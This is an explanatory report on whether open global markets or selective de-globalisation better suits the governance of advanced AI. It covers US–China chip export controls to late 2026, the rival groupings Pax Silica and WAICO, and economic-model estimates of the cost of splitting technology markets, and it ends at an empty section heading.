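# Is globalisation or sensible de-globalisation the better structure for managing transformative technology?

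## What are the two structures being compared?

A transformative technology is one whose effects on the economy and on power are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the leading candidate today. Governments that expect such effects have to decide how to organise the trade, research and investment behind the technology. One option is globalisation, the integration of markets, supply chains, research and capital across borders, including with rivals. The other is selective de-globalisation, which its advocates tend to call "sensible", in which a government cuts or limits particular ties with rivals for stated reasons and keeps the rest. The dispute mostly concerns the United States and China, but its outcome also affects any country that buys chips or AI services.

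### The AI stack

Engineers and officials call the layers that AI depends on the "AI stack". The bottom layer is minerals and energy, which provide the metals in chips and electrical equipment and the electricity that runs them. Above it are chipmaking tools, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Next are the chips themselves, which for AI are mostly processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Data centres house, power and cool thousands of these chips to provide compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the system gives useful outputs. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The top layer is applications, the products people use, from chat assistants to drone targeting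 software.

Some of these layers have many suppliers and others have very few. A chokepoint is a step controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. Von der Leyen (2023), in *Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations*, said that the European Union relied on China for 98 percent of its rare earths and 93 percent of its magnesium. Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, said that the United States made around 10 percent of the world's semiconductors. Both speakers were arguing for less dependence and their figures are three years old, so the figures are better evidence of mutual dependence than of today's market shares. Weaponised interdependence is political scientists'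 term for using a central position in such a system to watch others or cut them off. Its main legal instrument in technology is the export control, which restricts selling or transferring goods or knowledge to named countries, firms or uses.

### Four positions on one scale

The disagreement is over how far countries should separate, since hardly anyone in this debate defends complete openness or complete separation. The table shows four positions within that range and what each would mean for a Chinese AI laboratory that wants to buy American-designed chips.

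| Structure | Default between rivals | What the laboratory can get |
|---|---|---|
| Open global market | Trade on the same terms as with anyone else | Any chip at the market price, plus American research partners and recruits |
| Global market with narrow restrictions on rivals | Trade, apart from a short list of exceptions | Ordinary chips and most research contacts, but not the most advanced chips |
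| Allied blocs with limited trade between them | Refusal in technology, apart from a list of permitted goods | Perhaps older chips under licence; its country still trades in food, clothing and the like |
| Full decoupling | Almost no trade or technology exchange | Nothing; it depends on its own bloc's stack |

The second and third positions both combine trade with restriction, but they differ in who must justify a decision. Under narrow restrictions, an official must justify stopping a sale, while a seller trading between blocs must justify making one. A technology bloc is a group of countries that trade and share technology freely with each other but restrict its flow to outsiders. The American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-initiated WAICO are recent groupings that may become something like this. Connector countries keep trade and technology ties with more than one bloc.

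The world economy can split into blocs without total trade falling, though discussions of de-globalisation often confuse the two. The IMF speech *Cold War II?* (2023) classes the Cold War as a period of fragmentation rather than de-globalisation, because trade rose relative to world output while the opposing blocs remained separate. *Slowbalisation in the Context of US-China Decoupling* dates a slowdown in trade, investment and the growth of supply chains to 2008, and notes that some writers call that de-globalisation too. The anti-corporate left has also used the word to mean taking power from multinational firms and returning it to local communities.

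### What "sensible" has meant in practice

"Sensible de-globalisation" covers the two middle rows of the table. It has no settled definition or single author. Officials have instead used a few related phrases, which differ in important ways.

In April 2022, seven weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, argued for "friend-shoring" at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She wanted supply chains to run through "a large number of trusted countries", so that no unfriendly state could use its market position in a key material or technology as leverage. This leans towards a bloc, but Yellen favoured groupings that other countries could join and said she hoped the world would not end up with a bipolar system.

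Europe's preferred term is "de-risking". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued in March 2023 that decoupling from China was neither viable nor in Europe's interest, and that Europe should reduce specific risks instead. She proposed strengthening European industry, using the EU's existing trade instruments more quickly, developing new defensive tools for sensitive fields (including AI), and aligning with partners. China supplied more than 20 percent of EU goods imports at the time, and she regarded most of the trade as harmless. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent also used the term in November 2026, saying that the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

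In April 2023 Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used a third image, the "small yard and high fence". The yard holds a few foundational technologies, and the fence is the controls around them. He described the American restrictions on advanced chip exports to China as tailored measures, limited to technology that could shift the military balance, and pointed out that trade between the two countries had just set a record. By his account, the policy belongs in the second row of the table.

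Others judged the same controls differently. Even Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist who has criticised over-ambitious globalisation for decades, had already concluded in *Reimagining the Global Economic Order* (Rodrik, 2023) that the controls aimed to stop China's rise as a high-tech power, and that Washington had given up separating military technology from commercial technology. Oren Cass, who heads the think tank American Compass, made the opposite objection. In a set of replies to Sullivan that Brookings published, he argued that de-risking was insufficient and decoupling essential. The same policy therefore seemed narrow to its designer, reckless to Rodrik and timid to Cass. "Sensible" de-globalisation has no clear meaning until somebody specifies which technologies it restricts and why.

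The case for open markets also has a moderate version, which is closer to moderate de-globalisation than the two sides' vocabulary suggests. *Deglobalisation and its discontents* (2020), a commentary The Strategist published early in the Covid-19 pandemic, accepts that globalisation does damage and that societies must become more resilient, but warns that import barriers raise prices, slow innovation and invite retaliation. Apostolos Thomadakis of the Centre for European Policy Studies, writing in Social Europe, leans further towards restriction: he thinks the 1990s model is beyond recovery and wants a "rebalanced globalisation" with redundancy built into supply chains and enforceable labour and environmental standards. Neither proposes autarky, the attempt to live without foreign trade, which Sullivan also ruled out.

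### Rodrik's trilemma and the thinner globalisation

The best-known theoretical argument for a middle position is the trilemma in *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?* (Rodrik, 2000). It holds that a society can fully have only two of deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics.

Deep integration requires more than low tariffs. Firms also face costs when product standards, subsidies or tax rules differ between countries, so a fully integrated market needs those rules to converge. Suppose voters in one country want to forbid AI systems from making hiring decisions. To foreign sellers of hiring software, the ban is a trade barrier. The government can drop the ban, which denies voters their say. It can hand the question to a supranational authority that answers to voters everywhere, which gives up the country's sovereignty. Or it can keep the ban and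 accept a less integrated market. *Taming globalization*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that Rodrik finds only the last option palatable. In 2000, though, he expected the nation-state to give way to global federalism within a century.

The trilemma applies only when all three terms appear in their full form, and integration comes in degrees and kinds. A country can buy foreign chips freely and still write its own rules for the models that run on them. The trilemma explains why full integration is politically unstable, but not how far short of it a country should stop.

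Rodrik proposes a "thinner" globalisation, similar to the Bretton Woods system of the decades after 1945, when governments cut tariffs on manufactures but kept control of capital flows and domestic regulation. In *The Future of Globalization*, Rodrik (2021) says it would include permissive rules on subsidies and industrial policy, and wider safeguards that let countries restrict trade to protect labour standards, privacy or national security. Countries could defend their own standards but not impose them on others. Rodrik illustrates this distinction with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In his view, Western governments could restrict the company's role in their own phone networks, but the United States went beyond self-protection and tried to destroy Huawei when it cut off the company's supply of American components worldwide.

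Under this scheme, binding global rules remain for two kinds of problem. The first is "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, which benefit a country only because they harm others. Rodrik cites Chinese limits on rare-earth exports, which exploited a near-monopoly to raise world prices. The second is providing global public goods, which benefit every nation regardless of who pays, so each is tempted to let others pay. His examples are a stable climate and defences against pandemics.

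Rodrik (2025), in *Globalization*, says the proposal would first require the United States to stop trying to undermine China's technological development, and China to stop bullying its neighbours, limit cyber-espionage and accept the status quo over Taiwan. If those conditions were met, much of the security case for technology blocs would already be gone. In 2023, Rodrik thought the good outcome was becoming less likely by the day.

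### Why AI is not an ordinary traded good

Trade theory grew up around goods like cloth, wine and cars. AI departs from them in ways that affect both structures.

Transformative technology is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military ends. Many machine tools are too, but their exporters can often tell a military order from a civilian one. A general-purpose model that helps a chemist find a drug may also help a weapons programme, and inspecting a chip in a data centre doesn't reveal what it will be used to compute next week. This makes it hard to confine restrictions to a "small yard" of technologies. Rodrik grants that the close ties between China's civilian and military sectors partly justify a broad approach, though he still thinks the American one went too far.

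A trained model is also easy to copy. Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of compute, but duplicating the finished file takes almost none. When a developer publishes the parameters of an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Even if the developer keeps the file secret, a competitor can try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but a model can cross borders without a physical shipment. Serving a model to millions of users still takes a great many chips, however, so control over hardware gives some indirect control over what people can do with a model. The right degree of openness may therefore differ from layer to layer.

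AI's harms also cross borders. Faulty brakes injure people near the car, but malicious software that a criminal writes with a model's help can reach any connected computer, whichever bloc the model came from. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of the field, lists three kinds of catastrophe that transformative AI could bring: destructive chaos from weak actors, a concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control over AI systems. These are arguments about the future, but if Bengio is right that all three risks are global, then protection against them looks much like Rodrik's second category, alongside pandemic defence. A supporter of thin globalisation could then consistently want separate markets for AI and common rules for its dangers.

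### The yardsticks

Any comparison of the two structures depends on how much one values innovation, security and safety coordination. Innovation is the rate at which useful new technology appears and reaches the people who can use it. Security is protection against hostile uses of the technology and against coercion by a supplier. Safety coordination is action by states or developers to reduce shared risks, ranging from exchanging test methods to setting binding limits.

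A single measure can help in one way and hurt in another. If the United States withholds advanced chips from China, the Chinese military may have less compute for its models, but so may a Chinese hospital group searching for new medicines. American chipmakers also lose sales that would have paid for research. Beijing may see the measure as an attempt to hold China back and respond in ways that confirm American fears. International-relations scholars call this spiral the security dilemma, and Rodrik expects the chip controls to cause it. Neither government then has much reason to tell the other about an accident in one of its laboratories. Openness can also both help and hurt, since publishing a model's weights speeds up research everywhere, including research by people who mean harm.

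Washington and Beijing are currently trying to combine elements of both structures. In the remarks where he spoke of de-risking, Bessent also said the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. He added that nobody should have illusions about their differences, and that the competition for AI supremacy would continue.

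## How far has AI already split into blocs?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese AI industries were largely separate in advanced chips. They still depended on each other for minerals and machinery, and developers in both countries could run many of the same models. The restrictions were still changing. China had suspended one export ban only until January, Washington had just brought a major new rule into force, and Congress was close to adding three more measures.

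### Minerals and chipmaking tools

China dominates the supply of minerals at the bottom of the AI stack. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened checks on graphite. Most observers saw this as retaliation for President Biden's new chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

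China suspended the ban in November 2025, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce. A year later it extended the suspension by just two months, to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that exporters still need licences and that the ban on sales to the American military stayed in force throughout. A pause on some of China's rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027. American chip companies can therefore buy these metals, but on terms that Beijing could withdraw within weeks.

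China buys chipmaking tools from foreign suppliers, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. Because export controls keep ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, that revenue must come from selling and servicing older equipment. The Match Act, one of the bills before Congress, would press allied governments to restrict sales of advanced tools to China and maintenance of machines already there. Without that maintenance, Chinese factories would start to lose the use of equipment they own.

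### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The US government has tightened its controls on chips, loosened them and tightened them again. The dates below come from a 2025 guest post on the Internet Governance Project's blog, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

| Date | American measure |
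|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department bans sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI chips, along with the most advanced chipmaking machines and design software |
| October 2023 | It extends the ban to the A800 and H800, weaker versions that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| From late 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, and advanced packaging, which joins chips together |
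| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that also covers some model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | Trump says that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to judge H200 applications case by case instead of presuming refusal |
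| November 2026 | It restricts the renting of American chips to Chinese companies, tightens limits on chip factories and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule |

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest line, and the January policy set strict conditions on its sale to China. Nvidia could ship no more than half as many to China as it shipped to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and those that passed through the country on their way to China incurred a 25 percent tariff.

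Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first, despite US approval. By July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries, and Beijing was issuing its own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. James judged that the deliveries came too late for Nvidia, because Chinese-made chips had already taken over the home market.

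Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the shipments had stopped. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* says she did not explain why. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* carried a Reuters report that some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia cannot have counted most of that stock in the quarter's sales, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far less than such a processor costs. The size and ownership of the stockpile are therefore uncertain. But China has clearly contributed to the separation, since Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and Beijing held back their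 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

China also needs foreign factories to make many of the chips its companies design. Under US rules, factories must presume that any chip they make with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI processor. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller means newer.) The November rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer lacks approved or authorised status, as Morrison Foerster explains. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has halted some Chinese orders until the customers obtain US licences. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), that leaves Chinese designers mostly with the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes.

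These limits affect much more than AI. The 16-nanometre generation is about ten years old, and manufacturers use it for phones, televisions and cars. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a report that TSMC had also paused some non-Chinese customers' shipments while it checked their paperwork. A rule that can delay television chips is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's "small yard", even if officials wrote it to catch disguised AI processors.

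### Data centres and rented compute

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could often rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how that business grew. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, barred shipments of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for" a company headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly cover a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold Chinese customers only computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

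The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a licence if they know that the data centre receiving their chips will provide significant compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, a small cluster for frontier training. Operators cannot avoid the rule by spreading the work over linked sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed if their owner begins to use them for Chinese customers. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have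 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it believes traders divert chips to China through those countries. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption.

It is doubtful that BIS has the legal power to do all this. It used to advise companies that export controls did not cover the sale of computing capacity, since the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it unusually attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

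Congress may soon make the controls harder to undo. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the four main bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. The Commerce Department can currently make those changes alone. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors and alert the government if they suspect diversion. The Match Act deals with chipmaking tools, and the Remote Access Security Act deals with rented compute.

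In early December, Eastland reports, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the first three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. None had yet become law. The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three, so the rule that most needs a firmer legal basis may not get one. Support for the bills grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Official sales figures therefore understate how much American hardware China has.

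### Are models splitting too?

A 2026 commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, argues that AI hardware is splitting into blocs but AI models are not. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and developers around the world already download and run Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is also very hard to detect. The commentary concludes that there will probably be two chip industries, while software is still shared and spreads easily between the blocs. It argues that this duplication would be expensive and would give neither government much of the security it wants.

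American law has moved in the direction this argument predicts. The Diffusion Rule created an export-control category for the weights of certain advanced models, and the November 2026 rule abolished that category while adding new restrictions on hardware. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Trump administration had refused to enforce the Diffusion Rule since May 2025, so the category had never worked in practice. Still, Washington chose not to revive controls on weights while it was tightening almost everything else.

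The argument is less convincing for proprietary models, because the developer keeps the weights and can switch off users' online access. One leading American company briefly did so in 2026, according to Caixin Global, whose commentary discounts the episode because capabilities leak out through distillation and open weights anyway. That may be true after some months, but it does little for a hospital or software firm that has built its work around one company's model and loses access overnight. Buyers can also choose to stop using a model. The University System of Georgia put DeepSeek on its list of prohibited applications soon after the model became famous in early 2025.

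Hardware has split only partly. ASML still earns a fifth of its revenue in China, and Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth of chips there as recently as October. The firm break is limited to the newest processors, the memory used with them and the machines that make them. It also affects models indirectly, because Chinese developers need chips to train and run them.

The evidence on research is thinner. Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester wrote in the Internet Governance Project post that joint projects between American and Chinese institutions had declined, that companies were cross-licensing fewer patents and that fewer Chinese papers cited American work. They gave no figures and wrote in 2025, before the latest restrictions. They also found large differences between fields, with China still relying heavily on American technology in basic machine-learning methods and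 the United States relying on Chinese manufacturing in robotics.

### Pax Silica and WAICO

Each government has also gathered partners around it. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors and critical minerals. At the group's second summit, in June 2026, 35 countries and regions signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which covers cooperation on research, computing infrastructure, energy and minerals (Outlook India, 2026). Around two dozen countries had joined Pax Silica itself, according to IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides*; signing the statement did not make a country a member.

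Fewer still signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. The ten signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the text, which Tulsa Today reprinted, they agree on the need to protect sensitive technology in AI supply chains whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. They also agree on the need to protect the infrastructure those supply chains depend on, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. They resolve to set up working groups, with five proposed so far on subjects that include supply chains and security. They do not name China, list any goods to withhold or promise one another free trade, so a government could sign the declaration without changing its policy towards China.

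China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental body to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

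Eight more states joined soon afterwards, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists all 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and South Africa, and most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. A council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The work programme consists of training, joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's role in governing AI. WAICO says it is open to any state, and its published aims include no restrictions on outsiders, though SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards in practice.

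Neither grouping is a technology bloc yet, and American export controls do not follow the division between them. BIS released its November rule on the same day that Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. The rule placed Singapore under the same new licence requirement as Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all members of WAICO.

Washington has considered making membership of Pax Silica exclusive. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The immediate problem was Kazakhstan, which had joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and was the only country known to belong to both.

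It is uncertain whether the State Department ever sent the letter. IBTimes UK reported that neither the timing nor the final wording was settled. The Caixin Global commentary states that Singapore had received a letter by August telling it to choose, three months after American officials assured it that it would not have to, but this is a single claim in an opinion piece. The San Francisco Declaration, which ten governments signed in November, does not include the demand.

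### A boom in AI hardware

While governments were adding restrictions, trade in AI equipment was growing fast enough to change national growth rates. The IMF counts South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand as the world's top exporters of AI hardware. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* reports that these four economies beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. South Korea grew at an annualised rate of 7.5 percent, against a forecast of 1.8 percent, largely because of semiconductor exports. The IMF also raised its 2026 forecast for Vietnam, citing technology exports.

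Nicolás Perrone, a professor of economic law at the University of Valparaíso, argues in Social Europe's *Hyperglobalization 2.0* (2026) that globalisation has sped up. He says people who see deglobalisation focus on tariffs and export controls and miss how fast data, computing power, energy and minerals now move to meet AI's demands. He also says the law is changing to suit these flows. Governments are under pressure to speed up permits for mines and infrastructure, and they treat environmental and labour protections as sources of delay.

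Neither the growth figures nor Perrone's argument shows that trade between the rivals is deepening. A memory chip that goes from South Korea to a data centre in Texas raises Korean exports whether or not China can buy one too. Perrone's example of faster permitting is a minerals initiative between the United States and the European Union, which are on the same side. A boom can also coincide with a split, as it did during the Cold War. The origin of the hardware is better evidence against a clean division. Malaysia and Vietnam both belong to WAICO, yet a good part of their growth comes from a boom that American technology companies are largely paying for.

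## What would dividing technology markets cost in growth?

Nobody has yet observed a complete split between economies as closely tied as those of the United States and China, so estimates of the cost come from models. Economists fit a simplified world economy to real trade data, then compare incomes with and without added barriers between two groups of countries. Published estimates of the loss range from a fraction of one percent of income to 12 percent. They differ mainly because modellers make different assumptions about how much trade stops, how easily buyers find substitutes, whether third countries must pick a side, and whether firms learn from the goods they import.

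### The static formula

Most estimates start from a formula that Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare published in 2012. They showed that several leading trade models, which rest on quite different assumptions, all imply the same gain from trade. If a country stopped trading altogether, it would lose this share of its real income:

1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how sharply buyers cut imports when import prices rise. A high elasticity means buyers can easily switch to domestic substitutes, so losing imports hurts less.

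A country that spends 90 percent of its money on domestic goods and has a trade elasticity of 5 would lose about 2 percent of its income if it ended all foreign trade, since 0.9^(1/5) is about 0.98. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would make up that loss in about a year. Losing trade with only one rival bloc would cost even less. On these numbers, a government could regard separation as inexpensive insurance.

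The estimated loss depends heavily on the elasticity, and economists disagree about its value for technology. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2023) uses 7.8 for electronic equipment, while *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021) uses 2.6 for a broader category that includes machinery. With λ still at 0.9, the loss is 1.3 percent at the first value and 4 percent at the second. Neither elasticity applies to a chokepoint such as ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, for which chipmakers have no substitute in the short run.

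The formula also assumes that a split would not change how productive firms are or how fast they improve. But a company that buys an advanced machine can study it, copy parts of its design and build better products with it. If trade spreads ideas in this way, ending it slows future growth as well as reducing today's income.

### When ideas travel with goods

Góes, then at the University of California, San Diego, and Bekkers, of the World Trade Organization, built a model around this kind of learning. In their model, a manager forms a new idea by combining an original insight with something learned from a supplier's product. What a country learns from each supplying country in a given period is proportional to:

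(share of inputs bought from that country)^(1−β) × (that country's productivity)^β

The model sums this over all suppliers, including domestic ones, and gives more weight to the sectors whose products a firm uses most. The parameter β measures how much the borrowed part of an idea matters. Góes and Bekkers set it to 0.44, the value that best reproduced the average and spread of actual growth rates when they ran the model over 2004 to 2019.

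Suppose a country buys a tenth of its inputs from a foreign supplier that is four times as productive as its own firms. If home productivity is 1, home suppliers contribute 0.94 to learning and the foreign supplier 0.51, for a total of 1.45. If imports stop, home suppliers contribute 1 and the foreign supplier nothing, so learning falls by 31 percent. This fall in learning slows productivity growth for as long as the split lasts, whereas the static loss happens once.

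A country learns the most from its first purchases from a supplier. If the country in the example cut imports from 10 percent of its inputs to 1 percent rather than zero, it would keep about 30 percent of the extra learning from trade. This is an argument for restrictions that allow some trade. But chip controls block the most advanced products first, and countries presumably learn the most from those.

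Góes and Bekkers assigned every country to one of the two blocs, leaving none neutral, by comparing how countries vote in the UN General Assembly. The Western bloc contains the United States, the European Union, Japan, other rich countries and Latin America. The Eastern bloc contains China, Russia, India and many poorer countries in Asia and Africa.

The economists then modelled two ways of separating the blocs. In "full decoupling", the cost of trade between the blocs rises by 160 percentage points. The extra cost is pure waste, and it eliminates 98 percent of trade between them. In "tariff decoupling", each bloc raises its tariffs on the other by 32 percentage points, the estimated increase if governments stopped cooperating on tariffs. Some trade continues, and governments keep the revenue. For comparison, the trade war between the United States and China had raised tariffs by more than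 21 points on average.

Across these scenarios, Western regions lose 1 to 8 percent of their real income over the period to 2040, with a median of 4 percent. Eastern regions lose 8 to 12 percent, with a median of 10.5 percent. The East does worse because it loses its most productive suppliers. Western productivity grows almost as fast as it would without the split, so nearly all the West's losses are static.

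When Góes and Bekkers remove the spread of ideas from their model, the losses become smaller and more equal. India's loss falls from 7–10 percent to 1–2 percent. Russia's hardly changes, because Russia is richer than India and buys fewer inputs from the West. The largest estimated losses therefore depend on the learning mechanism, and the evidence for its size is indirect. With β at zero, the model produces average growth of 2.2 percent a year for 2004–2019, compared with actual growth of 3.6 percent. In calibrating the model, Góes and Bekkers attribute the difference to ideas that arrived with imports. They allow for growth in the workforce and in capital, but better schools and government also helped poor countries catch up. If those mattered much, the model overstates the losses from a split.

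The results also depend on which countries are in each bloc. India is among the biggest losers because its UN voting record puts it in China's bloc, yet in November 2026 it signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration. When Góes and Bekkers tested moving Latin America from the Western to the Eastern bloc, its losses rose by 100 to 150 percent.

Their most useful experiment for judging selective de-globalisation separates the blocs only in electronic equipment. Losses range from 0.4 to 1.9 percent. Productivity in China's electronics sector falls about as much as under full decoupling, but little of the damage spreads to other sectors. A government that thinks advanced chips are dangerous in a rival's hands might well accept those losses.

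The loss may not stay so small, for two reasons. The model uses trade data from 2014, when electronics were a modest input to most other work. If hospitals, law firms and warehouses come to depend on AI, a shortage of good chips will slow all of them. The experiment also assumes that trade in everything else continues as before, but China responded to American chip controls with its ban on mineral exports.

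### When third countries must choose

Cerdeiro and colleagues, writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied a split in the market for high-tech goods, which they define as electronics, machinery and transport equipment. In their model, they raised barriers until at least 95 percent of trade in these goods between rivals disappeared. The model includes losses from lower trade, less efficient use of labour and capital, and slower flows of foreign knowledge.

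They considered a split between China and the United States, one between China and the whole OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and a three-way split between China, the United States and Germany. They modelled each split in two versions. In one, other countries keep trading with everyone. In the other, which they call "preferential attachment", each country joins the technology hub it trades with most and gives up high-tech trade with the rest. The table shows the long-run effect on output of a split between the United States and China, counting only the effect of using labour and capital less efficiently.

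| Country | Others trade with both sides | Others must choose a side |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.6% | −1.4% |
| United States | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| Japan | +0.1% | −1.0% |
| South Korea | +0.1% | −2.0% |
| Malaysia | +0.4% | −1.5% |
| Germany | 0.0% | −3.3% |
| Mexico | +0.4% | +0.8% |

Forcing countries to choose a side turns small gains into losses for Japan, South Korea and Malaysia, and it costs Germany more than it costs either rival. Mexico gains because most of its trade is with the United States, where it would face fewer competitors. When Cerdeiro and colleagues add the other two channels, the harsher scenarios cost many economies around 5 percent of GDP. If Washington made Pax Silica exclusive, as the State Department's draft letter proposed, and extended that demand to trade, it would put its own allies in the scenario shown in the right-hand column.

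Cerdeiro and colleagues also contradict Góes and Bekkers on whether the West learns from China. They used patent citations and research spending to estimate how much knowledge flows between leading countries, and found that foreign research added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in each of them between 2000 and 2013. Even after they lowered China's research figures, which looked too high for the patents it produced, China contributed more to most other leading countries than any of the traditional European leaders did. If only the United States and China separate, the United States loses almost as much from the reduced flow of knowledge as China does.

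Góes and Bekkers reach the opposite result because they judge the quality of a country's ideas by its output per worker in 2014, when China's was low. That measure is a poor guide to AI today, since developers around the world now build on Chinese open-weight models. Cerdeiro and colleagues err in the other direction by assuming that a split stops the flow of knowledge completely for eight years, even though American engineers could still read Chinese papers and patents.

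The IMF's range for the long-run cost of trade fragmentation, 0.2 to 7 percent of world output, similarly depends on how severe the barriers are assumed to be and how much it costs firms to adjust. In 2023 the IMF's *The High Cost of Global Economic Fragmentation* put 7 percent at about $7.4 trillion, roughly the French and German economies combined, and warned that technological decoupling would add to the loss. Because the two ends of the range describe different policies, a midpoint would be of little use to a government considering a particular one.

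### Adding AI to the models

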